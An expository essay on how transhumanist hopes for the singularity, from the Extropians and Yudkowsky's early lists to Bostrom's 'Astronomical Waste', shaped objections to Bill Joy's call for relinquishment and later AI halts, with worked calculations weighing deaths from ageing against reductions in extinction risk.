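# Transhumanist hopes for the singularity as a reason not to halt AI

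## Transhumanism, the singularity and the call to give up AI

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human minds and bodies. An organised movement formed in California in the late 1980s, and through the 1990s its followers talked mostly to one another, in a small magazine, at conferences and on e-mail lists. Several of the people who first argued at length that artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity came from this circle. They expected to live to see machines more intelligent than any human and thought such machines could be lethal, but most of them still wanted to build them. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy asked the world to give up the most dangerous lines of research. The leading transhumanists who answered him refused, either because they wanted what the machines would bring too much to forgo it or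 because they thought nobody could stop the machines from coming.

### The Extropians, SL4 and the Singularity Institute

Max More, a British philosophy student, did most to get the movement started. At Oxford in the mid-1980s he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes its clients after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them (The Observer, 1995). He moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity and met Tom Morrow there. Together they worked out a philosophy of "extropy", a word they meant as the opposite of entropy. They printed 50 copies of the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. It had several thousand subscribers by the time it moved to the web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a sympathetic but worried portrait by an AI researcher who knew some of the members.

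The Extropians' e-mail list dates from 1991. Sources disagree about when the Extropy Institute, the non-profit body behind it, was founded. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, gives 1992, while Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* gives 1990. The institute stayed small, and its third conference, in San Jose in August 1997, drew 165 people to hear Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) famous. Goertzel thought that the vast majority of Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. People with those politics would probably have resisted a state ban on almost any technology, whatever they hoped for from AI.

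Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, was one of the younger members. He wrote the first version of the essay *Staring into the Singularity* at 17, and in March 1999 he started a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the singularity deliberately. The singularity, in this community, meant the point at which minds smarter than humans appear and the future stops being predictable. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), Yudkowsky described the Extropians list as, more than anything else, the original parent of his own.

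A second list, SL4, carried its first message on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a vision of the future is. He moderated SL4 more tightly than the Extropians list was. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), a message inviting subscribers to a chat on a server lent by the Extropy Institute, he described SL4 as a list for advanced topics and not for free speech.

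On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky and two Internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its tax filings gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe an AI built so that it reliably acts for the good of humanity. When the institute won charitable status in 2001, he wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to implement the singularity directly. The institute later became the best-known source of warnings about AI, but it began as a project to build it. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in January 2013.

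Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who made his career at Oxford, brought the same interests into universities. He and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, in 1998, according to Lifeboat Foundation. The association overlapped a good deal with the Singularity Institute, which sponsored its annual conference in 2004 and 2005. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an encyclopedia article, lists Bostrom among the institute's associates, along with the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey and the investor Peter Thiel.

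### What they hoped for

Many of the Extropians put longer life first. More thought it absurd to accept "natural" limits to the human lifespan, and his *Principles of Extropy* (2003) described present humans as a stage between their animal ancestors and a posthuman future. In this literature, a posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans whose abilities far exceed any present human's. One way to become posthuman was uploading, or copying a person's mind onto a computer so that it runs on hardware the person can repair, speed up or replace. The Extropians also expected abundance from nanotechnology. Drexler had described "assemblers", molecular machines that would make almost any product for about the cost of wood and help to cure cancer and clean up the environment.

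Not everyone in the circle expected humans to share in all this. Hans Moravec, a roboticist the Extropians admired, told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that it hardly mattered what people did, since they would drop away like a spent rocket stage. Goertzel, who retells the exchange, found this view hard to reconcile with More's picture of a benevolent superhuman. More wrote that "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies makes sense", so long as caution did not turn into stagnation.

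Superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field, mattered to these hopes because it looked like a shortcut to all of them. While other Extropians concentrated on life extension, nanotechnology or robotics, Yudkowsky proposed to build a computer that would solve those problems for everyone. The blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) reproduces the Singularity Institute's argument that technology is a product of intelligence, so a smarter mind can produce better technology, including a mind smarter still, and progress accelerates. Yudkowsky wanted to begin with a "seed AI", a program of modest ability that could repeatedly rewrite its own code, becoming a little better at rewriting it each time.

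The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that progress is limited by a shortage of thinking, rather than of experiments, materials or time. The second is that each improvement in AI makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder. The third is that the resulting mind would want to help, which Friendly AI was supposed to ensure.

Fear of nanotechnology was a second motive for pursuing AI. Yudkowsky (1999) called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and AI the best candidate for preventing that, in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he posted to the transhumanist lists on 1 January 2000. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that a superhuman mind would exist before anyone could fight a war with self-copying molecular machines. On this view, slowing AI down would have left humanity exposed to something worse.

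### Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy was the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and he had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. His alarm began in the autumn of 1998, when he talked with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar at a conference. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle said this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had thought of such a future as science fiction, and hearing it predicted by an engineer he respected unsettled him. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described how people would gain near immortality through robotics.

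The passage in the book that troubled Joy most described how people might come to rely on machines for so many decisions that switching them off would amount to suicide, or how a small elite might control the machines and have no further use for everyone else. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought him criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He then read Moravec, who expected robots to displace humans as northern mammals had once displaced South America's marsupials. Joy's last comfort was his belief that computers would stop improving around 2010, but in the summer of 1999 a physicist friend told him that electronics built from single molecules was now practical. He now expected machines a million times as powerful as a personal computer by 2030, enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec described.

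In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned of the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. He distinguished them from nuclear weapons because a bomb goes off once, whereas a robot, an engineered germ or a molecular machine can copy itself and get out of control. These technologies also require no rare materials or large plants, so a small group with the right knowledge could do enormous harm. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil himself, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

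Joy rejected the other ways of avoiding the danger. He thought that colonising space would leave most people behind and that the same dangers would probably follow the colonists. Drexler had suggested a nanotechnological shield, a sort of immune system for the living world, but Joy thought it might attack what it was meant to protect. The only option he saw left was relinquishment, meaning that people should limit the most dangerous technologies by no longer seeking some of the knowledge behind them.

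He did not think this was hopeless. The United States had unilaterally abandoned its biological weapons programme, and treaties against biological and chemical weapons had followed. He admitted that checking compliance would be much harder this time, because companies rather than governments were doing the work, for profit, and the same research had both harmless and dangerous uses. Inspectors would have to examine private businesses on an unprecedented scale. Scientists would need something like a Hippocratic oath, and the courage to report colleagues.

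Joy also criticized the hopes themselves. He granted that the three technologies might cure most diseases and lengthen life, and that the vision of near immortality "drives us forward". But he argued that nobody should pursue immortality without considering the added risk of extinction, that it was one utopia among several, and that a society built on altruism might be a better goal. He was telling transhumanists that their ambition was part of the danger. The weakness of his proposal was that it did not say which research on intelligent machines should stop, who would decide, or what would happen if one large country declined.

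On 12 March 2000, five weeks after the first message on the SL4 mailing list, a subscriber forwarded a *Washington Post* report on Joy's warning to the list. The text survives in a reply from Greg A (2000). Kurzweil answered Joy that October in *Promise and Peril*. According to the summary printed with Kurzweil (2000), he held that the developments Joy warned about were inevitable, and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of giving the technologies up. Max More also wrote a reply, and later developed his objections to precaution into a general rule that he named the proactionary principle.

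### Value reasons and feasibility reasons

Suppose two parents are discussing whether to take away their daughter's phone. The mother gives a value reason against the ban when she says that it would be bad even if it worked, because the phone is how the girl keeps her friends. The father gives a feasibility reason when he says that the ban would not work, because she would borrow someone else's phone.

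One person can hold both reasons, and people who dislike a proposal usually do. A way to tell the reasons apart is to imagine that the practical obstacle is gone. If the father had a lock that his daughter could not get round, he would stop objecting, but the mother would not. Someone who holds both reasons will go on objecting whichever one is removed, which makes it hard to say afterwards which of them mattered. The reasons can also reinforce each other, since a parent who wants the girl to keep her phone will be quicker to believe that no lock could ever work.

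Some objections to a halt seem to concern both its harms and its feasibility. For example, a halt that stopped careful AI developers but not careless ones could be worse than no halt. That harm would come from the halt's failure to reach everyone, so the objection is about feasibility.

Yudkowsky's *Plan to Singularity* gives both kinds of reason not to halt AI. He thought a complete and enforceable ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States unless the singularity became a major public issue. But he also told his readers to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if they passed, and he mentioned moving the project to Australia or China. He would have had little need for these plans if his only reason had been that a ban was impossible. In that document, at least, he also opposed a halt because he valued the singularity, and his doubts about a ban made regulators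 seem less of a threat.

Some value-based reasons for rejecting a halt to AI were not hopes for the singularity. The race against nanotechnology gave Yudkowsky a reason based on survival, and libertarianism gave the Extropians one based on opposition to coercion. How much the hopes mattered to the movement as a whole therefore depends on whether its members would have accepted a halt they believed could succeed, or rejected it because of what they would have lost.

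### Permanent ban, conditional halt, short pause

How strongly transhumanist hopes count against a halt depends partly on the kind of halt proposed. A permanent ban would give up every benefit of superintelligence, so it is the worst kind for anyone who expects AI to end ageing. It is also the hardest to enforce, since it would have to hold in every country, against each new generation of cheaper computers, for as long as civilisation lasts. Joy's relinquishment came closest to a permanent ban, since he named no end date and no condition for resuming the research.

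A conditional halt stops development until something happens, such as a proof that a superintelligence would be safe. The loss from halting depends on how long the condition takes to meet, and if nobody ever meets it, the halt becomes a permanent ban. Another problem is that someone has to judge when the condition has been met, and everyone else has to accept that judgment.

A short pause halts some kinds of AI development for a stated time, such as six months. People who object on value grounds can cite only the losses from that period, unless they expect the pause to be extended. People who object on feasibility grounds also have a weaker case, since a pause needs fewer developers to agree, and for less time. They can still argue that it would achieve too little.

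Someone who strongly wants superintelligence can therefore reject a permanent ban and still support a pause or a conditional halt, since a superintelligence that killed everyone would not cure anyone's diseases. Hope for the singularity is a strong reason to reject Joy's proposal. It is a reason to reject a pause or a conditional halt only with further premises, especially about how much a delay would reduce the risk and how many people would die in the meantime.

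## Deaths from ageing as the price of delay

The simplest way to put a number on the harm of a halt is to count the people who would die while it lasted. The argument has four steps:

1. About 150,000 people die every day.
2. Most of them die of ageing, that is, of diseases that rarely kill the young.
3. A superintelligence would end most of these deaths soon after it arrived.
4. So each day of delay costs roughly that many lives.

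Anyone who accepts all four steps has a strong reason, based on values, to oppose a halt. At 150,000 deaths a day, a six-month pause would lead to about 27 million more deaths and a ten-year halt to about 550 million. These figures do not depend on whether anyone could enforce the halt. The argument assumes that the superintelligence will be friendly and that it is bad for old people to die.

### 150,000 lives a day

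In a January 2001 mailing-list message titled *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, Yudkowsky wrote that one of the "primary moral drivers" behind the singularity was to stop a planetary death rate of 150,000 lives a day. He said he had held this view since the first day he heard the word "singularity". He was replying to another subscriber, Jim Fehlinger, who had written that Yudkowsky did not care what became of humanity so long as it lasted long enough to produce a superintelligence, and that this attitude was part of what gave people like Bill Joy "the willies". Yudkowsky was defending himself against a charge of indifference, so he had a reason to put this motive first. But in the same message he listed several beliefs he had given up, which makes it easier to trust him about the ones he said he had kept.

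*Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explains why Yudkowsky expected the deaths to end soon. He asks what happens when AIs do the research that makes computers faster. His answer, which the blogger Papworth (2005) quotes in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, starts from the premise that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by researchers. Once AIs match human researchers, the first doubling still takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, after which the speed is, on paper, infinite. Yudkowsky worked out a date of 2021 and added that he would "like to do it sooner".

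The economist Robin Hanson objected to this reasoning on the Extropians list in November 1996, arguing that computer power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the doubling itself. The essay also leaves a gap in the argument from deaths, because a mind that thinks infinitely fast still has to find out how human bodies age.

Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), a hostile opinion piece, says that Yudkowsky made his 2021 forecast in 1996 and soon changed the date to 2025. By January 2001 he had brought it forward to 2008.

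Other members of the lists used the same argument without the figure. In April 1999 a subscriber asked why he should spend time and money on a singularity that was going to happen anyway. Dan Clemmensen answered that it was inevitable but its timing was not, and that it would do little for people who died before it came, "and one of them might [be] you". He also thought humanity was probably in a race between the singularity and some catastrophe such as a war, a plague or a comet. Clemmensen thus had a feasibility reason against a halt, since he thought the singularity would come anyway, and a value reason for wanting it soon.

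He added that if there was a difference between a "good" singularity and a "bad" one, and people could influence which they got, then doing so would be humanity's last and most important job. He did not think people could. If he was right, delay would have no benefits to weigh against the deaths, because nothing anyone did in the meantime could improve the outcome.

Clemmensen appealed to his reader's self-interest, but Yudkowsky seems to have feared for other people's lives rather than his own. In July 2001, in his early twenties, he told the Extropians mailing list that anyone under forty had "a cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age, and that he worried about whether his grandparents would live long enough. A subscriber who signed himself Reason replied that he really did not see this.

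### The dragon and the king

*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) makes the moral case for ending ageing through a story about a dragon. Bostrom wrote a first version in 2001, and the final one appeared in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. The dragon demands ten thousand people every evening, then eighty thousand, then a hundred thousand. The victims are always old, although in the story the old are as healthy as the young. Because nobody can hurt the dragon, people organise their lives around it. The king builds a railway to carry the victims, scholars study how to run the trains more efficiently, and orators argue that the dragon has its place in the natural order.

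Then some engineers work out that a missile made of a new material could pierce its scales. The king is busy with a tiger that has killed one farmer and ignores their petition. At a public hearing his adviser on morality explains that it is a blessing that life is finite. A small boy shouts that the dragon is bad and that he wants his granny back, and the king gives way. The missile takes twelve years to build. When it kills the dragon, the king weeps because they could have done it five or ten years earlier and saved millions.

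Bostrom wrote that the dragon in his fable represents ageing and that looking for a cure is "an urgent, screaming moral imperative". If the cure came in 25 years instead of 24, he wrote, more people than the population of Canada would die as a result, at a rate of about 70 a minute. He gave no source for the rate, but it comes to about 100,000 a day, which is how many people the dragon was eating by the end of the fable.

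The king in the fable also chooses to delay. A week before the launch date, the chief scientist tells him that the missile is ready. Launching at once would save seven hundred thousand people, but if the missile missed, the engineers would need about four years to build another, so he sends her back to check everything again. Bostrom did not calculate when the delay would be justified. The dragon would kill about 146 million people in four more years, so the 700,000 deaths from a week of checking are justified if the checks lower the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point.

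Bostrom's moral is about a public programme of research into ageing, and he did not mention AI. To use the fable against a halt to AI, one has to treat superintelligence as the missile. The comparison then breaks down because the consequences of a miss are so different. In the fable, a miss would have caused at most a four-year delay, and the worst test accident killed several hundred people in a hospital. People who fear superintelligence think a miss would kill everyone, and a king who believed that would have waited much longer than a week.

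Some readers will reject this argument from the start because they agree with the king's adviser in Bostrom's fable. Bostrom took much of the adviser's speech almost word for word from living opponents of life extension, and cited the bioethicist Leon Kass, who had defended natural limits to human life. A person who thinks that a full life should end will not count most of the 150,000 deaths as a loss. Bostrom replied through the boy, who cannot argue but knows that he has lost his grandmother. This is a strong reply about grief, but it does not settle what a society without ageing would be like. Bostrom left overpopulation and the loss of meaning for the survivors to sort out.

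### How many of the deaths count

The daily number of deaths is the least disputed part of the argument. It has grown, and in the mid-2020s about 62 million people died each year, or 170,000 a day, out of a population of about 8.2 billion.

Ageing accounts for a smaller number, which depends on what counts as a death from ageing. Doctors rarely give old age as a cause of death. They record heart disease, cancer, stroke or dementia, which ageing makes much more common at 80 than at 30. Bostrom's figure of 100,000 a day is two-thirds of Yudkowsky's 150,000, and two-thirds is a reasonable estimate of the share of deaths that a cure for ageing alone would have prevented. Two-thirds of the current total is about 41 million deaths a year.

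Infections, accidents, childbirth and violence cause most of the rest. A believer in superintelligence may expect it to end these deaths as well, by making everyone rich and every medicine cheap. Tuberculosis is evidence against expecting that to happen quickly. It still kills more than a million people a year, although doctors have had antibiotics that cure it for decades. The people who die lack a clinic, a diagnosis or the money for a full course of pills. More intelligence could help to deliver those things, but a shortage of intelligence does not seem to be the main reason they are missing.

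### How fast a superintelligence could cure ageing

The argument that delaying AI would let people die of ageing depends mostly on the claim that a cure would soon follow advanced AI. Ray Kurzweil made the boldest version of this claim. He expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years' worth of progress at the present rate, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of his ideas, describes the world he promised as one without poverty, disease or want.

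Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more careful claim in an October 2024 essay with the same title. He predicted that AI could help biologists make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years, and thought this might double the human lifespan. He did not expect this to happen overnight, because experiments on living things take time, some of the data do not exist yet, and laws and institutions slow progress.

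Critics of such forecasts take these obstacles more seriously than he did. To learn how human bodies age over 30 years, someone has to observe them, because reading what other people have written is not enough. Economists make the more general point that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test, a machine that designs it in an afternoon shortens the whole process from ten years to about eight.

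Amodei answered that trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work. An invented example supports his point. Suppose that 5,000 people aged about 70 take a drug, another 5,000 take a placebo, and 2 percent of the placebo group die each year. If the drug halves the death rate, about 50 people in the treated group will have died after one year, against 100 in the placebo group, and chance would almost never produce such a gap. If the drug cuts the death rate by only a tenth, the numbers will be about 90 and 100, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and the trial will have to run for about eight years.

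Even a drug that halved the death rate would be far from a cure for ageing. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so halving it would give each person roughly eight more years. To end deaths from ageing, researchers would have to find treatments that kept working for many decades, and wait to see whether they caused harm later. Uploading would not avoid this problem, because someone would have to be uploaded before its long-term effects were known.

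Past optimism about ageing gives some reason for caution. Bostrom cited a straw poll at a conference of gerontologists, reported in 2004, in which most participants thought it probable or "not improbable" that researchers would be able to comprehensively rejuvenate middle-aged mice within 10 to 20 years. Those 20 years have passed, and nobody has established such a treatment for mice, let alone for people. The gerontologists were not assuming help from a superintelligence, so this is better evidence of how hard the problem is than of how quickly one could solve it.

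Slow trials weaken the case against delay less than they seem to. Suppose a cure for ageing needs 20 years of testing after superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence comes a year later, so does the cure, and the people who die of ageing in that extra year would otherwise have lived. The length of the trials changes which people die because of the delay, but the number stays much the same.

A halt would delay the cure by less if some of the slow work could go ahead without the superintelligence. During the halt, biologists could go on following patients, collecting data and testing drugs, perhaps with the help of weaker AI. If in one year they got through eight months of work that the superintelligence would otherwise have had to wait for, the cure would come only four months late, and a third as many people would die because of the halt as if it came a full year late. Some of the slow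 work can be done in advance, such as recording how thousands of people age, but biologists cannot test a drug that nobody has thought of yet. How much of the work can be done in advance is an open question, and it matters more to the number of deaths a halt would cause than how many years the trials take.

A year's halt may also postpone superintelligence by less than a year, because computer chips could keep improving in the meantime and help researchers make up some of the lost time once they resumed work. That would reduce deaths from the delay, but also whatever safety the halt was meant to provide.

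### How much safety a year has to buy

Whether the deaths justify refusing a halt depends on what the halt achieves, and one calculation can include both. Let N be the number of people alive, D the number who die in a year, p the chance that a superintelligence built now would kill everyone, and s the share of the year's deaths it would prevent if it did not kill everyone.

Waiting a year has a benefit if people use the time to make the machine safer. If the chance of killing everyone falls by some amount, the expected number of lives saved is that amount times N. The cost is the D × s people whom an earlier superintelligence would have saved. But it would have saved them only if it was friendly, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the expected cost is D × s × (1 − p). Waiting therefore saves lives on balance if it lowers p by more than

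D × s × (1 − p) / N.

With D at 62 million, N at 8.2 billion, s at 1 and p close to 0, this comes to about 0.76 percentage points. A year of delay would be worth its deaths if it cut the risk from, say, 5 percent to 4, and would not if it cut the risk from 5 percent to 4.5. Those are the assumptions least favourable to waiting. The threshold falls if the superintelligence would save fewer people or is more likely to kill them:

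| Share of deaths prevented (s) | p near 0 | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Two-thirds | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| A quarter | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Each figure is the number of percentage points by which a year's delay must reduce the risk. Two of the columns roughly match published views. According to Torres (2025), a philosopher and critic of the transhumanists, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10, and Yudkowsky now puts the chance of annihilation above 95 percent. Ord's estimate is only a rough guide to p because it includes disasters that leave survivors and allows for the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence.

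The reduction in risk needed to justify a delay is smallest for people who fear AI most, because if AI would almost certainly have killed everyone, those who die during the delay lose very little by it. More people die during a longer halt. A halt that removed a 10 percent risk entirely would be justified for up to about 13 years, since at the present rate about a tenth of everyone alive would die in that time.

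No one has measured how much a year of delay reduces the risk, and people who agree about the number of deaths can disagree completely about that reduction. In a message of January 2001, Yudkowsky described one of the beliefs he had given up, that a superintelligence would turn out friendly without any additional effort. By that belief, a halt could not make AI any safer, and the deaths during it would bring no benefit. Once he accepted that extra effort could be necessary, a halt could provide time for it, and the same concern for 150,000 lives a day could have been a reason to wait.

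The sum counts deaths, so it gives the same weight to a child of 10 and a woman of 90. Without a cure for ageing, everyone alive today will eventually die, which is why Max More has called ageing a kind of serial extinction. A permanent ban on superintelligence would therefore delay the deaths of people now living without reducing their number. By this count, strangely, building a machine with a 95 percent chance of killing everyone next year would be better than never building one, because there would be a 5 percent chance that most people now living escaped death altogether. Few parents would take that bet on behalf of a 10-year-old. Counting years of life, as Bostrom did in 2026, would give some weight to the child's 70 or 80 remaining years, but would still leave out everyone not yet born.

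## Future lives lost by delay and by never building AI

The people who might live in the future could vastly outnumber those alive now, so how much would be lost by halting AI depends on how much they matter. On the impersonal view, the good lives of possible future people count as much as those of people alive now. On a person-affecting view, only what happens to people who exist, or will exist anyway, counts. Bostrom compared the two views in a short 2003 paper and found that the impersonal view gives much less reason to hurry, even though the future has far more value on that view.

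### Lives lost per second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the fact that stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. A civilisation with very advanced technology could use it to support people living good lives, so every year before humans settle space is a year of energy gone for good. To put a number on the loss, he took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and reasoned as follows:

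1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion.
2. A planet-sized computer, built with molecular nanotechnology and powered by one star, could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, so one star could run 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ simulated human minds at once.
4. All the stars together could run 10¹³ × 10²⁵ = 10³⁸ minds.
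5. If each simulated life lasts a century, every century of delay costs about 10³⁸ lives.

A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹.

For the many people who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, he made a second estimate, which assumed 10¹⁰ biological humans living around an average star. That gives 10²³ people at a time, and a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second of delay. He gave no source for the ten billion people per star. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) assumed only one habitable planet for every thousand stars, with a billion people on it, or ten thousand times fewer people per star. At that density the supercluster would still lose about three billion lives per second.

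Bostrom set out and rejected the argument that these numbers make speed more important than anything else. By that argument, bringing the settlement of space forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity has ever done.

### One percentage point against ten million years

A delay loses a slice of the future, but extinction loses all of it. Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He did not print the sum, but it is short. Suppose that the settled future would last T years and be about equally valuable in each of them. A delay of d years loses d/T of the total. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds 1/100 of the total. The two are equal when

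d = T / 100.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, d is 10 million years. If T is five billion years, the figure Bostrom later used for the average life of a star, d is 50 million years. This calculation assumes that humanity would otherwise be almost certain to survive. If its chances were only 50 percent, the same cut in risk would be worth a delay about twice as long, because there would be an even chance that no one would be alive to enjoy the lost years.

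The number of lives per second cancels out of the calculation because it multiplies the loss and the gain equally. A reader who thinks simulated minds are worthless still gets 10 million years. The huge numbers matter when Bostrom compares reducing existential risk with other good causes, such as fighting malaria, but not when choosing between speed and safety.

A year's delay has to cut the risk by up to about three-quarters of a percentage point to be worthwhile if we count deaths from ageing, but by only one ten-millionth of a percentage point under Bostrom's impersonal calculation. He concluded that "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians should be to reduce existential risk.

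According to an encyclopedia entry for effective altruists, also titled *Astronomical waste*, authors who use the phrase now usually mean the cost of extinction or of a failed expansion into space, rather than the cost of delay. Peter (2007) had already read the paper this way in a blog post, summarising *Astronomical Waste* as an argument for devoting philanthropy mainly to preventing extinction.

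The calculation also assumes that the future ends on a fixed date, so a later start makes it shorter. The philosopher Toby Ord questioned this kind of assumption in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). If humanity lasts until the stars burn out, speeding up progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the much better final one. But if some invention will destroy humanity soon after its discovery, speeding up progress only brings the end closer. In that case, a one-year delay would give humanity an extra year without losing anything.

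On the impersonal view, the more serious danger of delay is that something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argued that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the others, and tends to raise it if not. The British government's Stern Review of climate economics assumed a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction per year. If that were right, and a superintelligence would remove the danger, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by up to 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is a million times the reduction needed to make up for the lost starlight, but far less than the reduction needed to make up for the deaths from ageing.

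### People who hope to live to see it

Bostrom then asked what a utilitarian should do if they care only about people who exist now or will exist regardless of the decision. This calculation leaves out almost all future people, because a large policy change affects who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg. A delayed future would therefore contain different people, and the delay would not make them worse off, since without it they would never have been born.

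If nobody alive when Bostrom wrote could live long enough to benefit from settled space, extinction would take about 40 years of life, on average, from each of the world's six billion people. He thought this loss was in the same range as those from world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not override everything else.

But Bostrom did not think anyone should be sure that people now alive would miss out. He thought a singularity or a cure for ageing might come within decades, and that forecasts of technology are too often wrong to justify putting the chance below about 1 percent. A 1 percent chance of an immense benefit can be worth more than a certain but ordinary one, as long as the benefit really is immense for the person who gets it. Bostrom acknowledged that it might not be. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people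 with far less money, so owning a galaxy might not make anyone much happier either. He replied that advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, which people might not tire of so quickly.

If that is right, a person-affecting utilitarian wants to avoid a catastrophe and wants people now alive to live until the benefits arrive. The second aim favours speed, and Bostrom wrote that such a utilitarian would have to balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of everyone dying in a catastrophe.

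An invented example shows how much the two views can differ. Suppose a superintelligence built now would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and 50 years of work would cut this to 5 percent. Suppose also that half of the people alive today would die in those 50 years, and that only a friendly superintelligence would end ageing and open up space.

| Choice | Chance that the long future happens | Chance that a person alive today lives to see it |
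|---|---|---|
| Build now | 90% | 90% |
| Wait 50 years | 95% | about 48% |
| Never build | 0% | 0% |

Someone who holds the impersonal view should wait, even if the work took a million years, but someone who holds the person-affecting view should build now if people alive today care most about living to see the long future. The table leaves out the ordinary years that people would enjoy in the meantime, which matter more to anyone who does not much want to live to 500. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out the person-affecting side in detail and left the impersonal side for later.

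### Never building it as a catastrophe

Both columns give a permanent ban the lowest score. Bostrom (2002) had already given a reason for this in *Existential Risks*, the paper that introduced the concept of existential risk. He defined it as the risk of an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second half of this definition, an existential catastrophe can happen without anyone dying.

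He called one such catastrophe a "crunch", in which human life goes on but humanity never becomes posthuman. The necessary technology might prove too difficult to develop, or a collapsed civilisation might have used up the resources it needed to recover. A religious or ecological movement might also take over the world, stop technological progress, and stay in power through surveillance or mind control. His example was Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence could come close to this.

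Bostrom also wrote that a failure to develop technological civilisation would be an existential disaster "because of the way we have defined existential risks". But a definition cannot show that anything is bad. Many people would call a world a great success if every generation for a million years lived in peace to the age of 90. Bostrom's definition would make it a disaster if that world could never become anything more.

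The argument for Bostrom's definition is the size of the loss. In 2013 he replaced the posthuman condition with "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. He used "permanent stagnation" for an outcome in which humanity survives but never reaches that level. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ more human lives. He estimated that biological humans could live a total of at least 10³⁴ years in the reachable universe, which is 10³² lives of a century each. A humanity that stayed on Earth would then have one ten-quadrillionth of the lives it could have had, so by this count permanent stagnation is almost as bad as extinction next year.

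A ban on superintelligence would not necessarily cause stagnation, since humans might still settle space without it, only more slowly. Bostrom added in a note that a civilisation can count as technologically mature without using every technology, as long as it could quickly develop and use them if it decided to. So people who could build a superintelligence and kept deciding not to would not have stagnated for that reason. But a lasting ban might have to restrict computers and research so tightly that people lost the ability to reverse it.

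The 2002 paper also contains a person-affecting version of the idea. Bostrom wrote that if a good posthuman future has to include many of the people alive today, then a smooth transition 80 years from now would be an existential disaster, and the 150,000 deaths a day would be part of a disaster already under way. He said this condition raised a deep problem about value, which he did not try to solve.

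### What Bostrom said about bans

Someone who holds the impersonal view and accepts Bostrom's figures has reason to reject a permanent ban such as Joy's relinquishment, but can accept a very long delay. In 2013 Bostrom described a delay of several million years as "brief" in this context. Someone with this view should even welcome a delay that reduces the risk from superintelligence by more than it increases other risks, so they could support a conditional halt like the one MIRI has called for since 2023.

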